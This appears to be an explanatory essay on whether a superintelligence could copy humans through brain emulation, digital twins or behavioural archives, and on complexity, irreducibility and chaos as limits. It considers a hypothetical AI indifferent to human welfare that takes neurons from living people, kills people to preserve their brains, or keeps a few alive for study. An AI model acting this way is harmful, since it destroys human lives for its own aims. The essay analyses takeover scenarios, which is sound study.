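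The most detailed attempt to work out how quickly an advanced AI could produce a human emulation is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), by djbinder, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. djbinder used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, so the figures are rough and some are wrong. In one appendix, a block of tissue one millimetre wide swells sixteenfold to a width of 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres, which makes the volume of gel in that calculation a thousand times too large.

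### Scanning one human brain

The main calculation is easy to check. An advanced electron microscope records up to 200 million voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, a second. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, which makes 5 × 10^17 voxels if each is ten nanometres wide. One microscope would need about 80 years to record them all, and twenty would need four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so

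80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years,

which djbinder rounds to 190,000. djbinder writes as though somebody had already scanned the mouse, but this must be a projection, because nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain in such detail. The Wellcome Trust's plan comes to 100 microscope-years, so the starting figure is reasonable.

djbinder puts the cost at around $100 billion. Each microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over a working life of three to five years. Those ranges allow anything from about $40 billion to more than $1 trillion, so $100 billion gives only the order of magnitude. It may also be too pessimistic about the resolution. djbinder says that 15 nanometres is fine enough to resolve synapses, and voxels of that width would reduce their number, and the microscope time, by a factor of 3.4.

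Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. At the speed Tavakoli and colleagues reached with LICONN, one microscope covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. A newer type of microscope, which lights up a whole sheet of tissue at once, records voxels 56 times faster than the standard one they used. Using it with LICONN would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000–250,000 each, the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost up to $4 billion.

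Nobody has yet combined them, and the faster microscope lacks the resolution to trace densely packed neurons. The estimate also covers only one round of imaging, which can show four to six kinds of protein. Schons worries that an accurate emulation might need hundreds of molecular labels. A hundred labels at five a round would take 20 rounds and raise the cost to about $80 billion, if the tissue could withstand so much staining.

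The scan would fill about 10^21 bytes, some 2,000 times the Wellcome Trust's figure for a mouse, but most of that is image data that could be discarded after processing. djbinder allows 100 bits to describe each of 170 trillion synapses, which comes to about two petabytes, and the properties of the neurons add less than 1%. That would fit on a hundred large hard drives, so the finished record of a person would be cheap to store. However, an AI that discarded the images could not go back to them for a detail it had missed.

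### The delay after human-level AI

Advanced AI could take over the proofreading, which would otherwise need 300 billion hours of human work at the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on the human cortex sample. djbinder argues that the remaining steps are physical and mostly have to be done in sequence.

| Step | Estimated time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons compute and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs at least two batches |
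| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt adds weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation, imaging and reconstruction |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. djbinder's very optimistic estimate is about six months, assuming everything works the first time and the AI spends around $10 billion on equipment, but djbinder thinks it could easily take more than a year. Elsewhere in the essay, djbinder speaks of several years.

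The first step is the most uncertain, because nobody knows how many experiments it would take to work out the update rules. A million measurements on laboratory-grown neurons might cost $100 million, and a hundred million measurements might cost $5–10 billion. Simulating the molecules in a synapse would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. But a superintelligence could invent better algorithms, while it could do little to make cells grow faster. It would pay most of this cost only once, because most of the rules are the same from person to person.

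The estimate assumes an AI that behaves much like a well-funded laboratory. One that was indifferent to human welfare could take mature neurons from living people instead of waiting months to grow them. It could also skip emulating a mouse and accept that its first few human scans would fail. The time needed to check long-term behaviour would be harder to avoid. To find out whether an emulated mouse still behaves like a real one after a year, the AI has to keep a real mouse for a year, and djbinder considers long-term behaviour especially hard to validate. An AI that demanded the same assurance about people would wait much longer than 20 months. It might preserve people's brains in the meantime, but that would mean killing those people before it knew what a scan had to capture.

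### Running one emulation

djbinder estimates that a single emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. The calculation begins with one of the more realistic models in the 2025 report, which divides each neuron into five compartments and updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. That takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for synapses, or about 200,000 chips. Moving the data in and out of memory so often would raise the number to at least 400,000.

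Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the updates are made when nothing has happened at the synapse. A program can wait to update a synapse until a spike reaches it, then calculate in one step how far the synapse has drifted since the previous spike. djbinder estimates that this would make the whole emulation 10 to 50 times faster. Storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again.

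Memory then becomes the limit, because a silent synapse needs no calculation but still has to be stored. Each synapse takes up about 20 bytes, including the extra data needed for learning, so 170 trillion of them fill about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing them takes about 44,000 chips, even though roughly 5,000 could do the arithmetic. The lower estimates assume that the emulation can drop its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory, along with the connections between chips, as the main hardware obstacle for mammalian brains. This is a limit of current chips, and doubling the memory on each chip would halve the number required.

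Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The chips could run the emulation at up to five times human speed. Each step of the model covers a tenth of a millisecond, so at that speed the chips have 20 microseconds to complete it, and simulating the neurons alone takes 11. At five times human speed, simulating thirty years of an emulated person's life would take six years and cost about $2 billion.

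The AI might run only a few emulations at a time. djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, which could run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. The AI could also use distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. djbinder thinks this would probably work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but is much less confident about months or years, because the full emulation might have to run through that whole period first to supply the training data.

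### Could a superintelligence find a faster way to scan?

djbinder thinks that even a superintelligence probably could not find a fundamentally better scanning method, but admits to not having looked very hard for one. The argument is that a scanner must collect petabytes of information about one individual, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in features about 15 nanometres wide. Some of it might be predictable from the person's genome or from other people's brains, but much of it comes from a lifetime of experience and exists nowhere else.

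This is a good argument that the AI would have to examine the whole brain closely, but a weaker one about how long that would take. The 190,000 microscope-years depend on how fast one microscope works, and the AI could build more microscopes or better ones. The chemistry could also take less time than djbinder's minimum of several weeks for preparing the tissue. In the appendix, each block passes through every stage in four or five days, and the AI could process many blocks at once. Smaller blocks would take even less time, since the time a chemical takes to soak in grows with the square of the distance.

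Scanning a living brain is limited more by physics. The best light microscopes reach only about a millimetre deep because tissue scatters light, and MRI signals become too weak to detect as the voxels shrink. djbinder adds that no known channel could carry petabytes out of a living brain without damaging it. Whether that is true depends on the time allowed and on what the channel has to carry. An optical fibre could carry the finished description, two petabytes, in a day at about 200 gigabits a second. But the raw images are about 500,000 times larger, so sensors inside the brain would have to process the images on the spot, and the heat from that computing could damage the cells.

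Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) considered whether emulation would arrive by 2063. In their abstract, they named the development of tiny probes that gather data inside a living brain as one of the two greatest uncertainties.

McKenzie and colleagues describe two proposals for using molecular machines on preserved brains. Robert Freitas proposes a mechanical system that would occupy the blood vessels and scan the surrounding tissue at a resolution of about 100 nanometres. Tiny robots would then repair the damage. He accepts that this would work only if everything that makes a person who they are is at least that large. The resolution is also much coarser than the 15 nanometres djbinder requires. Ralph Merkle proposes taking the brain apart layer by layer and recording the position of its atoms or molecules, in about a thousand times more detail than a scan from the blood vessels. McKenzie and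 colleagues say that this seems to break no known law of physics, though it is far beyond current technology. Their respondents gave molecular nanotechnology an average 53% chance of ever being able to revive people preserved by 2025, compared with 23% for repair like Freitas's.

Merkle's method would still destroy the original arrangement of the brain, which supports djbinder's view that a detailed scan has to be destructive. But it could remove the speed bottleneck. A trillion machines, each reading a thousand voxels a second, would read 10^21 voxels in about 12 days. Nobody knows how to build these machines, and a superintelligence might not work it out quickly. Still, this would be an engineering problem, and djbinder gives no physical reason why it could not be solved.

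Faster scanning would shorten only the last of djbinder's three steps, so it would bring the first human emulation forward by a few months at most. It would have a much bigger effect on how many people the AI could record. Even with the improved expansion microscopes, scanning a thousand people within ten years would take 1.6 million microscopes. At $4 billion a brain, scanning everyone alive would cost hundreds of thousands of times the world's yearly economic output. An AI limited to such instruments would have to scan a small sample of people and rely on cheaper records for everyone else.

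## How much of a person can be rebuilt from recorded behaviour?

A superintelligence that lacked the resources to scan everyone would have only behavioural archives for most people. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a language model trained on a diary to invent any childhood memories the diarist left out, and a model built from a behavioural archive has the same problem.

Many different minds could have produced the same diary. Suppose two women each write that they went to church every Sunday for twenty years. One believes in God, and the other goes to please her mother. If both diaries end while the mothers are still alive, a model trained on them cannot predict which woman will stop going once her mother dies.

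Information theory gives this a general form. Let *B* be the state of a person's brain and *R* the record she leaves. The entropy *H*(*B*) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about *B* before seeing the record, and *H*(*B*|*R*) measures how uncertain the observer remains afterwards. Then

*H*(*B*|*R*) ≥ *H*(*B*) − *H*(*R*),

so a record cannot remove more uncertainty than it has bits. Clever processing does not get around this, since nothing computed from *R* alone can contain more information about *B* than *R* does. General knowledge of human beings does help, because it makes *H*(*B*) smaller to begin with. A superintelligence that understood people well could rule out most conceivable brains before it opened the diary, and the diary would then only have to supply what distinguishes this woman from other people.

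### A lifetime of speech

A person's speech contains little information, by a rough calculation. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found that human languages convey about 39 bits a second. They studied 17 languages and multiplied the information in each syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. A syllable carries 5 to 8 bits, depending on the language, and 5 bits corresponds to a choice among 32 equally likely syllables. Speakers of languages with less informative syllables talk faster, so the information rates are nearly equal.

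If someone speaks for 2.5 hours a day (an assumption, not a measurement) for 80 years, the total is

39 × 9,000 × 365.25 × 80 ≈ 10^10 bits,

or about 1.3 gigabytes. The structured map of a brain's synapses in the last section took up about two petabytes, more than a million times as much.

This comparison is a weaker objection to archives than it seems, because much of the detail in a brain map may never affect behaviour. People remain much the same even though their brains form and remove synapses every week. Ten billion bits could also hold the answers to ten billion yes-or-no questions, which is more than anyone is likely to ask about one person. But most of the bits in an archive record everyday matters such as lunch, traffic and other people, rather than answers to questions a superintelligence would ask.

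Words are also only part of what a person does. Video captures tone of voice, hesitation, posture and what people look at when they think nobody is watching. At five megabits a second, a continuous video of an 80-year life would fill about 1.6 petabytes, nearly as much as the brain map, but most of the footage would reveal little about the person. File size is therefore a poor guide to how well a recording would predict someone's behaviour. Researchers have to test that by building models from records and comparing them with the people recorded.

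### Models built from interviews and questionnaires

Researchers call a model of a particular person a digital twin. They usually make one by giving a large language model a long description of the person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, producing an average of 6,491 words per person. Participants also completed surveys, a personality test, five economic games with real money and five psychology experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The main test was to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS),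 a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers withheld the person's answer to the question being predicted and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | GSS answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
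| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The best simulation reproduced participants' answers 92% as well as the participants did themselves, but giving everyone the most common answer would have reached 75%. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between 75% and 100% that the simulation closed, which was about two-thirds.

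Retest consistency isn't an upper limit on a model's accuracy either. Someone who would say "yes" to a question on four days out of five would give the same answer on two randomly chosen days only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicted "yes" would be right 80% of the time.

The other main source of evidence is *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), a public dataset. It surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, with 500 questions on personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other subjects. Participants spent an average of 2.42 hours answering. Twins built from the answers were 72% accurate on questions held back for testing, or 88% as accurate as the participants' own retests. These figures aren't comparable with the GSS percentages because they come from a different measure, which gives partial credit for near misses.

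Single scores like these can hide important failures. A model might get a population's average answer right without correctly predicting which people would answer differently, or distinguish people well on familiar subjects but fail on a new one.

### Predicting group averages

Averages should be the easiest to recover, because individual errors can cancel out. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share an article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. 1,784 people took part, and their digital twins answered the same questions.

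The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from asking roughly ten people. A superintelligence could therefore have estimated the human average about as well from ten living subjects as from nearly 1,800 of these twins.

Adding more twins would not help much, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, less worry about targeted advertising and more willingness to pay taxes for health care. The twins also gave the right answer to every question that had an objectively correct one. A population forecast based on them would make people look better informed and more agreeable than they are.

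The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating such simulations, cites an earlier experiment with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups that found a similar loss of variety when language models posed as members of those groups.

Richer descriptions reduce these errors. When Park and colleagues replaced demographic details with interviews and surveys, the average error on GSS questions fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. The simulations still exaggerated the effects of psychology experiments, by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2. They ranked the experiments well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, but there were only five experiments. Such simulations might be useful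 to an agent that wanted to know which of several interventions would change people's behaviour most and did not need to know by how much.

Some uses of simulation do not require a model of any particular person or actual population. One experiment listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* assigned human leaders to teams of AI agents, then measured how the same leaders affected teams of people. The two measures of leadership correlated at 0.81, so the agents could stand in for human team members well enough to identify good leaders.

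### Telling one person from another

In the same 19 studies, Peng and colleagues compared twins given a person's full record with twins given less information. Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the human answers |
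|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could be chance, but they did improve the correlation. This can happen because a model can put people in the right order while getting their actual answers wrong. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second correctly predicts who feels less in control.

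A correlation of 0.2 is too low to save much work. Suppose a researcher has twins of an entire population and wants to know its average answer to a new question. She asks *n* people chosen at random and uses their answers to correct the twins. If ρ is the correlation between twins and people, the best weighting of the two sources makes her estimate as precise as if she had asked

*n*/(1 − ρ²)

people without using twins at all. With ρ = 0.2, asking 960 people would do the work of asking 1,000. To halve the number of people, ρ would have to be about 0.71.

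In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data. They found that twins could reproduce an average human effect while revealing little about which individuals departed from it. They then tried a study of how supporters of each American party think the other side sees them, where knowing someone's party should help prediction. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed. Correcting the twins with human answers made the averages more accurate but could not add information about individuals that the predictions lacked.

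The most useful analysis of why twins fail separates each answer into parts. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, treat an answer as the sum of

average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + her particular response to this question + noise.

Someone who rates everything highly has a high general tendency. Someone who likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less has particular responses that a general tendency would not predict. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

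The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Using these repeated answers, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 6.4% of the variation between people answering the same question came from general tendencies, 54.8% from particular responses and 38.8% from noise. The digital twins recovered about a tenth of the stable particular responses, while the participants' own earlier answers recovered 58%. Most of what the twins missed was therefore lasting facts about the person rather than changeable moods.

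Ahn and colleagues also tried predicting that everyone would give the average answer of the other participants. This beat the language models in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On their reconstruction of the original Twin-2K-500 test, it was 92.6% as accurate as people's own retests, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The method uses no information about the person being predicted, so a score as high as the twins' does not by itself show that a model has captured what is particular to that person.

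The GSS study is partial evidence on the other side. Its best simulation beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, and it agreed with the person it represented more often than with a simulation given no personal information (73% against 64%). Peng and colleagues found the reverse for their twins. The difference is probably due in part to what the questions were about. The GSS asks about work, religion, family and politics, which people discuss when they tell the story of their lives. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues found that the model recovered much more about individuals on policy questions than on other subjects.

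Records that weren't made for prediction may be harder to use. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts did not systematically reduce the errors. The models tended to do best on people with middling scores, for whom a generic answer is nearly right. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the personality scores directly, its answers reflected them fairly consistently, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. It seems to have had more trouble inferring the traits from the posts. The study used GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and other models that are now old, so a better model might infer more from the same posts.

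### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A superintelligence would want to know what people would do in circumstances the archive does not cover, so it would have little use for a twin that could only repeat recorded answers.

Some apparent successes in new circumstances come from published research in the model's training data. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment.

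Training a model on human answers may not help it predict answers in new studies. Ahn and colleagues examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 170 social science studies. The fine-tuned models were clearly better only on the studies they had trained on. One explained 7.57% of the differences between people in those studies, but 0.73% in 40 studies kept out of the training. Another version, trained by a different method, explained 1.83% in the new studies, while GPT-4o-mini, a different model without the extra training, explained 1.77%.

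The most ambitious attempt to cover new situations is Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned it on text descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made more than ten million choices. They trained it to predict a participant's next choice from the instructions and what had happened so far in the experiment.

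Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choices these people made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported average log-likelihoods.) Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

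The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. When a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of 60%, against 54% for a specialised model. In a gambling task with three options instead of two, the figures were 66% and 38%. On logical reasoning problems, a subject excluded from training, Centaur gave 19% and ordinary Llama, without the extra training, gave 15%. Centaur can therefore generalise beyond the experiments it was trained on, even to a new field, though it still gave people's choices there a low probability.

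Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the text. They took the four tasks on which it had performed best and deleted the instructions. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, and did so again when the instructions were replaced with an order always to choose the letter J, which a model that followed instructions would have obeyed. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two tasks. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so the next one can be partly predictable even without a description of the task.

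Deleting or replacing the text made Centaur significantly worse, so it was using more than the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding say their results do not invalidate the general approach. If a model's only purpose is to predict human choices, continuing to do so after receiving an absurd order might even be useful. But an agent would need to detect when the shortcuts stop working, because a habit of repeating choices in gambling tasks would be a poor guide to whether someone would hide a neighbour from the police.

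Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of thought. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether its success reflects cognitive modelling or effects specific to its dataset. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans. Centaur simulates people's choices without emulating their minds. That might not matter to an agent that wanted only forecasts, but one that wanted to know why people chose as they did would have to use other evidence or use Centaur to test its own theories.

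Centaur has not solved the problem of individual differences either. It predicts a participant's choices largely from his earlier ones in the same experiment, rather than from his life history. When Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for digital twins, it performed worse than GPT-4.1, the general-purpose OpenAI model behind their other twins. They acknowledge that the cause may have been the older Llama model it is built on or the way they formatted the data.

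### Weak models or missing information?

These results may only show the limits of early systems, and the archive may contain much more about people than current models can find. It is also possible that the missing facts were never in the archive, in which case a superintelligence could not find them there either.

There is direct evidence that current models waste information. Ahn and colleagues gave the same Twin-2K-500 records to ridge regression, a simple statistical method decades older than language models. It explained 15.35% of the variation between people, about three times the language model's 5.28%. The regression had a slight advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. A superintelligence might often have such answers too.

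Better use of the records also helped in the GSS study. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, matched 69.0% of answers when given a person's interview and survey, and 75.2% after also training on other participants' records and answers. The extra training helped mainly when the model had detailed records. With the same training but only demographic details, it matched 62.2%.

General improvements in language models have so far closed this gap only slowly. Peng and colleagues found that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4.1. The first version of the GSS study, in 2024, reported that simulations based on interviews were 85% as accurate as people's own retests. With Claude Opus 5.5, the interview alone gives 87%, though the researchers may not have scored exactly the same questions. The slow progress could mean that the interviews contain little useful information that models haven't already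 used, or that developers haven't been training their models to imitate individuals.

Other results point more clearly to gaps in the records. Even the regression recovered only about a quarter of the stable differences between people (15.35 out of 61.2 percentage points). The rest was real information about those people, since they gave similar answers weeks later, but neither method recovered it from 500 other answers. More generally, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) treats every digital twin as lossy, because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

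In the economic games, participants decided how much real money to share, keep or entrust to others. Their choices were quite stable over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.90. Yet none of the simulations predicted those choices better than simply using the sample average for everyone, and the average error was slightly larger with interviews and surveys (0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with demographics (0.27). People may not know, or may not say, how they behave when generosity costs them money. If so, a longer interview would still leave out that information, whereas bank records might help.

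More text of the same kind seems to bring diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Adding survey answers to the full interview raised accuracy to 72.8%, a larger gain than the one from an extra hour and a half of interview.

A superintelligence would have more varied records than any of these researchers, and it could fill some of the gaps in one person's archive from other people's. A childhood event missing from a woman's diary might appear in her brother's letters, a school report or the background of a neighbour's photograph. Combining archives would not recover an event that nobody recorded or a thought she never expressed.

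None of the experiments can show how much would remain missing. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. Researchers could test this by finding pairs of people with nearly identical records and asking both something new. If their answers differed, and each person repeated their answer a month later, no model could have predicted both reliably from what the records had in common. The more often this happened, the less a better model could improve predictions without better records.

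An AI that knew what it wanted to learn could fill many of the gaps while people were alive by asking them or watching what they did. Questions it thought of later would be harder to settle, because no archive would contain anyone's answers to them. But if it had kept a few hundred people alive, it might need to ask only them. It could use their answers to work out how to interpret everyone else's archives, much as the regression used data from some participants to predict others.

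## Does human complexity or unpredictability make a copy impossible?

Better models and fuller records could fix many of the failures of today's digital twins. Tom Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that one limit would remain however good the technology became, because only humanity itself would be a complete map of humanity.

Dekan argues that an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would lose something irreplaceable if it destroyed humanity, for three reasons. A human life may have no description shorter than itself. There may be no way to predict human society except by letting it run. Society may also be chaotic, so that details too small to measure eventually determine what happens. Dekan presents these properties as likely rather than proven. Even if humans have all three, it doesn't follow that an AI could not copy them.

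### Does incompressible mean uncopyable?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The first billion binary digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A string of *n* random bits almost certainly has a complexity close to *n*, because there are 2^*n* such strings but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

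Dekan suggests that the shortest program for a person's life might be as long as the life itself, and infers that the AI would have to recreate every atom and neuron. But data that can't be compressed can still be copied. Any laptop can perfectly copy a gigabyte of random noise, which has no shorter description. If a person is incompressible, the AI needs more storage. The two-petabyte estimate for a map of one brain's synapses already assumes no clever compression. The AI might need far more detail than that, but how much it needs depends on which details affect behaviour, not on whether they can be compressed.

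Complexity is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) discusses an alternative called sophistication, which separates structure from randomness. It splits the description of *x* into a program that lists a set *S* of similar strings and a number that picks *x* out of the set, which takes log₂|*S*| bits. The sophistication of *x* is the length of the shortest such program for which the two parts together take about *K*(*x*) bits. For random noise, *S* can be the set of all strings of the same length, which a very short program can list, so noise has almost no sophistication despite its high complexity.

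A human life presumably has a good deal of both complexity and unpredictability. A complete record of a woman's walk to work would include her route, her pace, the shop where she stops and the exact position of every footfall. An AI that kept her habits but discarded the footfalls would lose most of the data but very little knowledge.

Complexity is a greater obstacle to an AI that can only watch people from outside. Aaronson considers an ideal predictor that starts with every program that might be generating someone's decisions. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and adjusts the weights as the decisions come in. In the long run, it predicts as well as if it had been given the right program at the start. But before then it may make as many serious mistakes as the right program has bits, and it can never rule out making another.

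Aaronson supposes that describing everything of interest about a person's brain takes 10^14 bits, roughly one per synapse, though he suspects the true figure is higher. Over an 80-year life, that is about 40,000 bits a second, enough for the person to keep acting in ways an AI failed to predict until she dies. This is a serious problem for an AI that has only records of her behaviour. A brain scan could avoid it by reading the bits directly, so the AI would not have to learn them gradually from its failed predictions.

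### Irreducible systems have no shortcuts

An astronomer can use a formula to calculate where an idealised planet will be in a million years without working out its positions in between. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that many systems, which he calls computationally irreducible, have no such formula. Even someone with all the necessary information can predict such a system only by going through almost as many steps as the system itself does.

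Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly change according to a fixed rule. Under rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value is 1 unless the cell and its two neighbours, from left to right, are currently 111, 100 or 000. The rule is simple, but nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the state of the row after a million steps.

Dekan thinks that human society is probably irreducible, and that an AI would therefore have to trace every interaction to know what people will do. An emulation would do that. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but not which machine carries them out or how fast. If the chips ran an emulated person at five times human speed, as djbinder estimates they could, the AI would have its answer in a fifth of the time the living person would take to reach the same point.

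Irreducibility makes it doubtful that a system using much less computation than an emulation, such as a small network, could imitate a person for years without going through the brain's own steps. Living brains also go through those steps, so an AI might keep people if they cost less to run than the chips an emulation needs. It would then be keeping them to save money, not because it couldn't copy them.

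A system that is irreducible in detail can still be predictable in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of automata into blocks and looked for a rule that described the blocks as larger cells. They found such rules for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including some that are irreducible at full detail. According to *Prediction* (2010), even rule 110 becomes relatively simple when viewed this way. The same work gives the example of the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature and pressure of the room follow simple laws.

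Dekan's point that rough models miss rare events and innovations is a fair reply, because there may be no simple rule for answering the AI's question. An AI could probably forecast next year's births from a few averages. But the founder of the next major religion might get her ideas from a single conversation, and to predict that, the AI would have to simulate society accurately and in detail.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

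Getting the details right is difficult in a chaotic system because small errors grow exponentially. Dekan illustrates this with billiards. The balls are round, so a slight error in where two of them meet becomes a larger error in the direction they leave, and each further collision multiplies it. According to figures Dekan attributes to the physicist Michael Berry, predicting the ninth collision would require allowing for the gravity of someone standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th would require allowing for every elementary particle in the universe.

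If δ₀ is the initial error, the error after time *t* is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable limit Δ, which happens at

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely lengthens the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of errors. If errors doubled every day, λ would be 0.69 per day, and the better measurement would add ten days. Each further ten days would require another thousandfold improvement, even for a superintelligence that could build excellent instruments.

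Nobody knows how fast small differences grow in a human life. Aaronson considers it an open question whether a microscopic change takes seconds, hours or days to alter a brain's activity on a large scale. Lives also depend on traffic, infections and other people. Even in a very good model of her town, an emulated woman would probably soon begin to live differently from the original. Dekan is therefore probably right that no copy could reveal everything the original would have done.

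An accurate copy can still diverge from the living woman, whose own life would also have gone differently if she had missed a bus. The emulation follows one of the lives she could have had, and the AI can run it again to see others. Weather forecasters similarly run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 12 of 50 runs, they can give a 24% chance of rain.

Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that is given the state of every air molecule as precisely as quantum mechanics allows and calculates a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. Adding a butterfly could change whether the storm happens but would hardly change the 23%, because the computer has already averaged over a huge number of possible histories.

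An accurate emulation of a person is better than the living person for learning how likely they are to make a given choice. Suppose an AI shows an emulated juror the same trial 1,000 times, with tiny random differences in her starting state, and she convicts 700 times. The AI can estimate her chance of convicting at about 70%, with a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points. It could not tell from a living juror's single verdict that she would have acquitted three times in ten.

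Aaronson points out that a butterfly probably can't change how often thunderstorms occur, whereas one neuron might lead someone to a very bad decision that affects the rest of her life, so the range of lives open to one person could be very wide. Studying rare events would also take many runs. An AI would need about a million emulated lives to expect one example of something that happens to one person in a million. At the $2 billion estimated for thirty years of one emulation, a million thirty-year runs would cost $2 quadrillion. Eight billion living people would supply about 8,000 examples. The difficulty of simulating rare events is the best support for Dekan's point about outliers, although the AI could save many runs by starting its emulations in circumstances that made the event more likely.

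### Which uses of humans does the argument protect?

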